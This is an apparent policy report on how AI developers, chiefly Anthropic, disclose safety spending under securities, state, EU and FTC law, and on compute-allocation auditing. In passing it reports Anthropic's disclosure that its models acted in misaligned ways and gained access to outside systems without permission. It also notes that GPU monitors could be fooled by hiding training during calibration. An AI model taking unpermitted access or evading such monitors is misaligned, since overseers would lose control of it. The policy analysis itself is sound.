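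Shareholders may soon lose even this option. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which it considers beyond its power, and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents (SEC, 2026, press release 2026-89). Companies and investors have relied on the rule for decades, but the SEC answers that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). The SEC also says the rule has kept states from developing their own law on shareholder proposals.

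As You Sow (2026), a shareholder advocacy group, objects that repeal would end federal protection of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk. Amazon's recent meetings suggest what could happen. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, SEC staff agreed on five, and four of the twelve reached a vote. The staff then stopped reviewing most such requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis. The staff ended the remaining reviews in August (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

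Companies could still choose to accept proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Its shareholders will vote again on a proposal about the misuse of its AI and cloud services on December 8, 2026. Anthropic's founders could defeat such a proposal by themselves even if the SEC kept the rule.

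## What do AI developers disclose about safety spending now, and under which law?

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, and the laws specific to them don't require them to disclose an amount. Anthropic is the best test case because in the autumn of 2026 it was writing for both the public and investors. It told the public what share of its research computing power had gone to safety in one week of July, but its draft prospectus for investors gave no figure for safety research.

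### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters reviewed the draft in September. According to The Indian Express, about 80 of its 261 pages of main text covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while 48 described the business. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. These statements did not show how much Anthropic spent on safety.

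Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on October 26, kept the warning about existential risk. Risk factors filled 94 of its 335 pages, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a later version of nearly 440 pages listed 88 risks. The first was that Anthropic's models had already behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and might do so again.

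The filing divides Anthropic's main costs by business function. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three: running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic also reported that its total computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. None of these figures separates out safety, and detailed press accounts of the public filing don't report a safety figure elsewhere in it. Safety researchers' pay and the computing power they use would mostly fall within research and development, along with the cost of making Claude more capable.

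Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. It filled in the table on November 2, according to The National Law Review. Anyone reading the October filing could see that these numbers were missing and ask for them. Readers are much less likely to notice a missing safety spending figure, because the filing has no empty row for it.

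### Would the amount have been material?

Anthropic's published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much it spends on computing for safety. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, as in the July week, Anthropic spent about $356 million on computing for safety in those six months. The true figure could be quite different because the July week fell just after the half-year and internal use may include work that isn't research. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

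| Benchmark, first half of 2026 | Amount | $356 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| Operating loss | $693 million | 51% |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | 0.4% |

A lawyer arguing against disclosing the safety spending figure could compare it with revenue or the net loss, and one arguing for disclosure could compare it with the operating loss. The net loss is a poor benchmark because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge from the rise in Anthropic's own valuation. The operating loss is not much better, because it is so small that almost any cost looks important beside it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made close to $1 billion of operating profit in the second quarter, which means that it lost about $1.7 billion in the first, and the half-year loss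 is the difference.

Materiality depends on more than the size of the amount. Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first, and it told investors that safety research competes with the models that bring in revenue. A reasonable investor could well want to know how much it spends on each. On the other hand, the 6 percent figure was already public when the S-1 appeared, so it was part of the "total mix" of information that the Supreme Court described in *TSC*. Either way, Anthropic would not have had to publish an amount, because no SEC rule specifically mentions safety spending.

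The prospectus gave more detail about the time and revenue Anthropic loses to safety measures. According to The Indian Express, the company delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect it from theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained access to outside systems without permission.

Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so those customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of this concerns safety, since some of the customers were probably rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers, but the sum is several times the estimated cost of safety computing for six months.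 Investors got the estimate because it bears directly on future revenue, whereas a budget for research into whether a model deceives its users has a less obvious connection to sales.

### The 6 percent and 12 percent figures

On September 17, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post intended to help the public follow how quickly AI is advancing. It reports how much of Anthropic's AI research is performed by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The safety figures are part of the data on computing power.

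In a sample from July 13 to July 20, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work included alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations. The 6 percent is a share of research and development computing only, which excludes the computing used to serve customers. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimates, it would be about 4 percent of all the computing Anthropic used.

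Anthropic called its estimate conservative. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted computing as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This goes against the company's interest in looking careful, which makes the figure more believable. But someone still has to decide when a project serves both aims equally, and a project that serves safety slightly more could presumably count entirely as safety work.

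Computing power is also only part of what safety research costs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged some of this research depends more on people than on computers. A team of 200 researchers who read transcripts and design tests might cost $100 million a year in pay while using hardly any chips, whereas training a new model uses enormous numbers of them. The 6 percent figure could therefore understate safety's share of the research budget in dollars, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without the pay figures.

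News outlets interpret the second figure, 12 percent, in two ways. Reuters, Infobae, Business Today and The Indian Express all treat it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research accounted for 12 percent of all research computing. Suppose research used 100 units of computing that week, 6 of them for safety. On the first reading, if AI agents drove 20 of the 100 units, then 2.4 of those 20 went to safety, as did 3.6 of the other 80, or 4.5 percent. On the EconoTimes reading, agents drove 12 of the 100 units, and safety's share of those 12 can't be worked out from the figure.

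The first reading is probably right, because many separate accounts agree on it. It would also mean that agents drove no more than about half of the research computing, since 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 units spent on safety overall. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two figures into a range of 6 to 12 percent of computing resources for "safety monitoring". That wording makes the category sound narrower and the denominator broader than they were.

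### How the two documents do on the five tests

Neither the S-1 nor the September post gives an informative figure for safety spending. The S-1 has an audited research total in dollars but doesn't divide it by purpose. The post separates safety from the rest, but Anthropic itself chose the categories, the week and the method.

Defining the categories is the harder problem. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how to separate work that makes AI more capable from other uses of computing, so that governments or companies could limit that work. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. Like Anthropic, they prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, since a company under a limit would try to relabel its projects. Two developers could follow this rule in good faith and still classify the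 same project differently.

A single week is also a weak basis for comparison. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of computing every week and other research uses 94. If the company starts a large training run that adds 50 units, safety's share falls from 6 percent to 4 percent although nobody has cut safety work. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, which would help outsiders spot such swings. It has also suggested that other developers publish similar measurements. The post gives no dollar amount, and so far there is no rival's figure to compare it with.

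Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor figures like these. In a separate exercise, it has already let the nonprofit METR review internal data and interview staff about how fast its models were improving. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. A safety share would reveal much less, so the same argument for withholding it would be weaker.

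Anthropic's computing power is a single resource shared by all its work, but the post shows that the company can evidently estimate how much goes to safety, at least for one week. This weakens a possible objection to mandatory disclosure, that a company with shared computing power can't separate out safety. An auditor would want records for the whole year and a written rule for dividing shared costs, but the company would already have an estimate to build on. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors check such records regularly.

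### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic remained a public benefit corporation when it listed, so it still has to balance its mission against profit, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. Its 2021 charter stated its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), though later versions are worded differently. This purpose is so close to safety that it might look like a natural legal basis for disclosing safety spending.

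Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires much less. Under section 366 of its General Corporation Law, the company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The law doesn't require the company to state an amount of money, use an outside standard, get an independent check or publish the statement, though a company can take on any of these duties in its charter or bylaws.

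Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report could therefore satisfy Delaware law without a spending figure. The board could change that on its own by adopting a minimum share of research computing for safety as one of its standards. The statement would then have to include facts about whether Anthropic had met that minimum. But a board that expected to miss the target could choose a different standard.

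The law also gives outsiders no way to demand more. Directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit, so people whom an AI accident might injure can't sue over a vague statement. Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth, if that is less. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone can buy a share, so a statement to its stockholders can't stay private for long.

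Public benefit corporations also do not have to file the annual public tax return required of American nonprofits, as Willison points out. The status is optional, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gave it up in Nevada in 2024. A spending mandate based on this status would therefore cover only the companies that chose it.

### The other developers

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta publish audited research and development totals every year, but those totals cover more than AI. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion in 2024. It records the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", an unallocated category that also includes corporate costs, so its figures for separate businesses don't isolate Google DeepMind's costs. Microsoft divides its results among three groups of products, none of which is AI. Meta has one segment for its apps and another for virtual and augmented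 reality, and its AI work mostly supports the apps.

At a company as large as Alphabet, even a large safety budget can fall below the 5 percent rule of thumb for materiality. If Alphabet had spent 6 percent of its whole research budget on AI safety in 2024, the sum would have been about $3 billion. That is far more than it could plausibly have spent, since much of its research had nothing to do with AI, yet it would have equalled only 2.5 percent of Alphabet's pre-tax income of about $120 billion.

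Under a new accounting standard, US public companies are due to show how much of each main expense line consists of items such as employee pay and depreciation, for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Because the breakdown is by type of cost rather than purpose, readers will learn how much of Alphabet's research cost is pay, but not how much of that pay was for safety work.

Some of these companies have volunteered figures outside their financial accounts. Microsoft wrote in its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that the company had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. That is much more than any figure an AI developer has published,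 but it covers a different kind of safety, such as removing harmful posts and accounts from social networks. It is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which concerns research on AI models.

SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, so it now owes investors regular reports as well. Its accounts combine AI with rockets and satellites. The Indian Express reported that SpaceX was valued at $1.77 trillion when it listed, so a safety budget large enough to transform xAI's research might still be too small to matter to SpaceX's shareholders. The merger therefore brought xAI under securities law but also made its safety spending less likely to be material.

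OpenAI is still private. It has submitted a confidential draft to the SEC but has put off its listing until 2027, according to the Hindustan Times. SEC staff can read the draft now, but OpenAI need not make it public until 15 days before it begins marketing its shares to investors. The journalist Ed Zitron has already reported on OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives headline figures from the accounts that do not show safety spending separately. They are $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft.

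In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. No law required OpenAI to make the promise or to report whether it had kept it, so the public learned about the shortfall from unnamed insiders.

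OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" in mid-2023, and developers' computing power has grown many times over since then. If OpenAI's had grown tenfold by the end of the four years, the promised amount would have been a small part of it. The 20 percent therefore isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research computing in one week of 2026.

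### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law aimed at the safety practices of frontier AI developers. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It applies equally to private companies such as OpenAI and publicly traded ones such as Alphabet.

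A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside evaluators and makes sure staff follow the framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

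None of these duties requires a developer to disclose how much money, how many staff or what share of its computing power it devotes to safety. A developer could comply by describing a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, without saying whether the team has 10 members or 500. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

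SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could apply to spending figures that developers volunteer. If a developer announced that 6 percent of its research computing went to preventing such risks when the true share was 1 percent, the state might have a case even if no investor had lost money. No court has tested this. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, and developers can avoid the risk by not publishing a figure.

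New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

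The bill that New York legislators originally passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. That threshold measured the cost of building models, not safety spending, and determined only who had to comply. The amended law instead uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as California's does. New York requires developers to disclose no more about their safety spending than California does.

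### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to regulating how much developers spend on safety. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

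In Measure 8.2 of the safety chapter, signatories commit their management bodies to ensuring that the people responsible for systemic risk have resources appropriate to it. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. This list is better than most spending rules in other industries because it includes computing power, which a developer can withhold from a safety team even while paying its members generously.

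The measure calls for enough resources, but it doesn't set a minimum, define safety spending or ask developers to publish an amount. The developer describes in its safety framework how it has assigned responsibility for the risks, and sends that framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary, which signatories have to publish only so far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

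The AI Office could ask developers for figures on safety spending. The Act lets the Commission request any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who doubted that a safety team had enough computing power could ask how much it had used and compare that with the amount used for training. Officials would have to protect trade secrets in the reply, so they would probably keep the figure confidential. A legislature, a journalist or a hospital that feared an AI-assisted attack would learn the figure only if the Commission decided to act in public.

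## Which legal basis would fit AI safety spending?

The European Commission could already demand safety-spending figures from AI developers, but the public might never see them. An SEC rule would put the figures in filings that anyone can read, but it wouldn't cover OpenAI while the company stays private. Every other legal basis has gaps too. For AI, the most important features are probably that the rule covers private developers and that the public can see the figures, because the people at greatest risk can't protect themselves by selling shares.

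### Six ways to require a figure

| Legal basis | Private developers | Who defines safety spending | Who checks | Who sees the figure | Durability and legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SEC line item | Not covered | The SEC, if it can show investors need the figure | An auditor, if the figure is in the accounts | Anyone | A later commission could repeal it, and courts might reject it |
| Act of Congress using SEC filings | Covered only if Congress extends the duty | Congress, with details left to the SEC | The same | Anyone | Hard to pass and hard to repeal |
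| New duty in a frontier AI law | Covered | The legislature or its chosen agency | Whoever the law names | Anyone, apart from redactions | Congress could override a state law |
| FTC orders | Covered | The FTC | FTC staff | Mostly officials | The FTC can stop asking at any time |
| Request under the EU AI Act | Covered if they offer models in the EU | The Commission, in each request | The AI Office | Mostly officials | Secure power, but no regular series |
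| Confidential survey | Covered | The statistical agency | The agency, lightly | Statisticians and approved researchers | Depends on yearly funding |

An SEC line item for safety spending would build on good accounts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a line item, that share would have to be divided further, between safety and everything else.

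Companies also risk more by misleading investors than by misleading readers of a blog. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed training a new model, and told the public a month later. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, accepts that something was delayed, but it adds that no outsider can check the dates.

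The SEC's authority to require a safety spending figure for the public's sake is doubtful, and the agency is currently removing disclosures. Congress could settle the question if it had the votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin looks instead to measures that both parties already support and to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A short reporting requirement might fit into one of those.

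A frontier AI law is the simplest place to require disclosure of safety spending. California's SB 53 already identifies the developers it covers, makes them publish reports and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so the legislature would only need to add safety spending to the reports and define it. Congress could do the same with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the bill would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

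A state law might not last, since some members of Congress tried in 2025 to block state AI regulation without putting federal rules in its place. Companies may also treat the required report as paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another "for real". A company would find it harder to keep two versions of a spending figure, provided the law defined the figure precisely.

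The European Commission has the firmest existing power, but can use it only to judge whether a developer complies with the AI Act. That power suits an official who suspects that one safety team lacks computing resources, but it is a poor basis for publishing comparable figures from every developer each year.

A confidential survey would be unusually hard to publish here because there are so few frontier developers. If three of them answered and the agency published a total of $1.5 billion, the one that spent $900 million would know that the other two spent $600 million between them. Statistical agencies generally withhold totals that reveal this much about other respondents, so the public might get no figure. The agency could add hundreds of ordinary software companies to hide the developers' spending, but the total would then reveal little about frontier AI.

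A duty in a frontier AI law seems the best fit of the six. It can cover companies because of the danger they create, define the spending category to suit the public's purposes, and require publication. But a legislature would have to act first, and the FTC could collect figures sooner.

### The FTC's powers and H.R. 8094

The FTC could send developers the same kind of section 6(b) order that it sends cigarette makers. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. The FTC might not need approval from the White House budget office to question so few developers, although the office's rules presume that it does if those companies make up most of an industry.

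The FTC based its 2026 demands on its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic did not list its shares until November 19 and OpenAI still has not, so the FTC's existing powers reach unlisted developers. The demands don't show that the FTC is interested in safety budgets, and it normally keeps what it learns in an investigation confidential.

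A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), would give the FTC a more public role. The agency would have a year to write rules on what developers must disclose about their general-purpose models. The rules would cover a company if its model met any one of four tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or similar interests
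- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

None of these tests depends on whether the company has sold shares, and the bill also covers nonprofits. The FTC could update the numbers, which would help if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. But the bill exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. A developer could argue that a model was exempt because anyone could download it, even though the developer could no longer control how people used it.

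The bill names eight kinds of information that the rules must include, and none is a spending figure. Most concern training data, testing and intended uses, and the last is the computing power used to train and operate the model. The FTC might try to add a spending figure under the bill's general instruction to improve transparency about the "operations of foundation models", but safety research is not obviously part of operating a model. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that for itself. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a ninth item on how the developer divides its computing power, staff and money between safety and other research.

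Under the bill, a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, with civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. Companies could redact information to protect security or comply with other federal laws, if they briefly justified each redaction. The bill doesn't list trade secrets as a reason for redaction, though it lets the FTC keep some sensitive submissions off its website.

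Americans for Responsible Innovation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America have endorsed H.R. 8094, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). But in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, suggests that companies may distrust an agency accused of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thinks the bill is more about creating grounds for lawsuits than about transparency.

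The bill's sponsors introduced it in March 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Measuring computing power from the logs

All six legal bases require a way to measure safety spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed method so far. Under its "verified compute allocation disclosures", developers would regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the result. The paper's larger aim is to slow AI development by moving computing power away from making models more capable, but the reporting method could be used without that policy.

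The developer first logs everything its AI chips do. The unit is the GPU-hour, one chip working for one hour. An example entry records a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with the person responsible, the training program and the dataset. What else goes into an entry depends on the type of work:

- **Research and development:** the code and data used, any jobs or AI agents that the work started, and the agent that started it, if there was one.
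- **Serving customers:** the customer's access key, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it later feeds into training. The log includes the conversation itself unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep it.
- **Internal use of models:** much the same, with a link to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- **Monitoring:** the model doing the monitoring and a link to the work it watches.

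The links matter because AI agents now launch much of the research. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a safety test and the agent starts a large training run along the way, the links let an auditor trace the run back to the request.

Next, the developer converts different chips into a common unit and has AI and human reviewers sort the work. Research counts as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define this precisely. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use computing labelled as non-capability work to make large advances in capability. The developer also estimates how much of its computing power sat idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

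Their example of the finished disclosure looks like this:

| Use | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 4 percent for other research is about 6 percent of all research computing, close to what Anthropic reported for its week in July. Adding the misuse classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the share to 11 percent. A developer could defend either figure as its safety share, so a law would have to specify whether protecting a finished product counts as safety spending.

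Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. Each would include the method, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They would put these disclosures in the developer's SB 53 framework at first, then move them as soon as possible to financial filings or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully once a false number could get them into trouble.

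Lifland explains that the auditor has two jobs. One is to confirm that the computing power it can see was used as the developer claims. The other is to make sure that the developer isn't using hidden computing power for other work, perhaps by renting chips through another company. A conventional audit of invoices and leases would help with the second job but wouldn't show what a chip was calculating.

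Physical measurements might help verify what developers declare about their AI workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's electric current for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detection program trained to recognize permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

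An operator could still fool the method by secretly running training while the monitoring program was learning what permitted work looked like, because the program could then miss hidden training. The test also distinguished training from other uses of a chip, but not safety work from capability work, so a model trained to study deception and a model trained to be sold would both count as training.

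Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because developers would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a developer had cut capability work from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent, as in their example. But the error may be too large to verify a figure for safety work. If they mean 6 percent of all computing, the error exceeds the 4 percent assigned to all non-capability research in their example, so the true amount could be zero. A law that only required disclosure would give developers less reason to cheat, which might reduce the error.

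When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal a day later, they said they were not very confident in any given detail and had published quickly because of the urgency. A regulator could reasonably copy their logging system now but test the categories at a few companies first, as the EPA did before its last pollution survey.

### One project, four safety shares

Dean and Larsen's rule is strict because they want to limit capability research. Westover and Sheffield have the same purpose and set three aims for a definition of capability work: restricting that work should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so after companies try to relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three aims, but they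 reject that option mainly because it would leave companies no computing power for safety research or for giving the public access to models.

Their definition therefore excludes activities such as "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exclusions if officials find them too hard to judge. That might work well for a limit on capability research, but if narrow safety work counted as capability work, a developer's reported safety share could fall to zero.

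Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing for research in a year. It uses 40 to test whether its models deceive people and 900 to make them more capable. The other 60 go to training a model to follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model less likely to do something dangerous that nobody asked for, and customers will also pay more for the model.

| Rule | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
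|---|---|---|
| Any gain in capability makes a project capability work | 40 | 4% |
| The developer splits the mixed project equally | 70 | 7% |
| The mixed project counts as safety because that was its main aim | 100 | 10% |
| Narrow safety research also counts as capability work | 0 | 0% |

The developer does the same research in each row. If 1,000 units cost $10 billion, the developer's reported safety spending ranges from nothing to $1 billion. Two rivals that used different rules could publish 4 percent and 10 percent despite doing identical work.

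A law meant to inform the public should probably make developers report mixed projects separately. If a developer spent 4 percent on safety alone and 6 percent on an instruction-following project with mixed purposes, it would report both figures, and readers would know that the true safety share was between 4 and 10 percent. A range is less convenient than a single number, but a single number would require dividing the mixed project precisely, which no one can do. The developer would also have less to gain by arguing over how the project is labeled.

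Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing power as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to limit computing. Doing the same in a spending figure would be misleading, because some safety research depends much more on people than on chips. The law should therefore also require disclosure of staff and pay, using the same three categories.

### What other proposals would require

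Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divide transparency into what companies should volunteer and what the law should require. They want developers to voluntarily share information about the science of AI, AI's ability to automate research, and how much of their own research they have automated. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how models should behave.

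Safety spending could fit either mandatory or voluntary disclosure. It describes how a company manages risk, which would favour a mandate, but it also reveals how the company divides its research effort, which would favour leaving disclosure voluntary. The history of pollution-control spending gives a reason to prefer a mandate, since companies that volunteered figures were not representative of their industries.

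*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for federal legislation, including independently audited risk reports, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. It also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a newly trained frontier model to help build its successor. None of these main measures would require companies to report safety spending. An evaluator inside the company could probably find out how much computing power the safety team had, but the public would learn the amount only if the law allowed or required the evaluator to publish it.

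Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) shows why a number would be useful. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, and Anthropic published the 6 percent figure a few days later. The two aren't directly comparable, because those efforts include policy work and people's time, but readers could begin to judge whether the fraction was substantial.

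Some people in the industry see Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, where a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers would let companies with large legal teams write the requirements and then shut out rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop AI development.

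These complaints are more serious for a waiting period or a licence than for a reporting duty, which doesn't stop anyone from building a model. A startup below the $500 million revenue threshold used in California and New York would have nothing to report. Capture could still happen when officials define the categories. For example, a regulator in a hurry might adopt Anthropic's method. A developer that did most of its safety work with people would then look worse than Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety. Testing the definition at several companies would reduce that risk.

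### Relabelling, secrecy and weak proxies

Developers would have reasons to relabel capability research as safety, much as insurers had reasons to relabel overheads as better care. Anthropic already has one, because its pause on using each new frontier model for capability research exempts safety work. The pause covers the model's first 14 days, and Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify as safety work.

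The random sample of 30 projects would help expose relabelling. If each is an independent draw weighted by computing power, a mislabelled project that used a tenth of the non-capability computing would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing in a given disclosure. One that used a hundredth would have a 26 percent chance. If it kept that share all year, it would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 fortnightly disclosures. But the developer writes the descriptions, so an auditor would still have to compare them with the logs.

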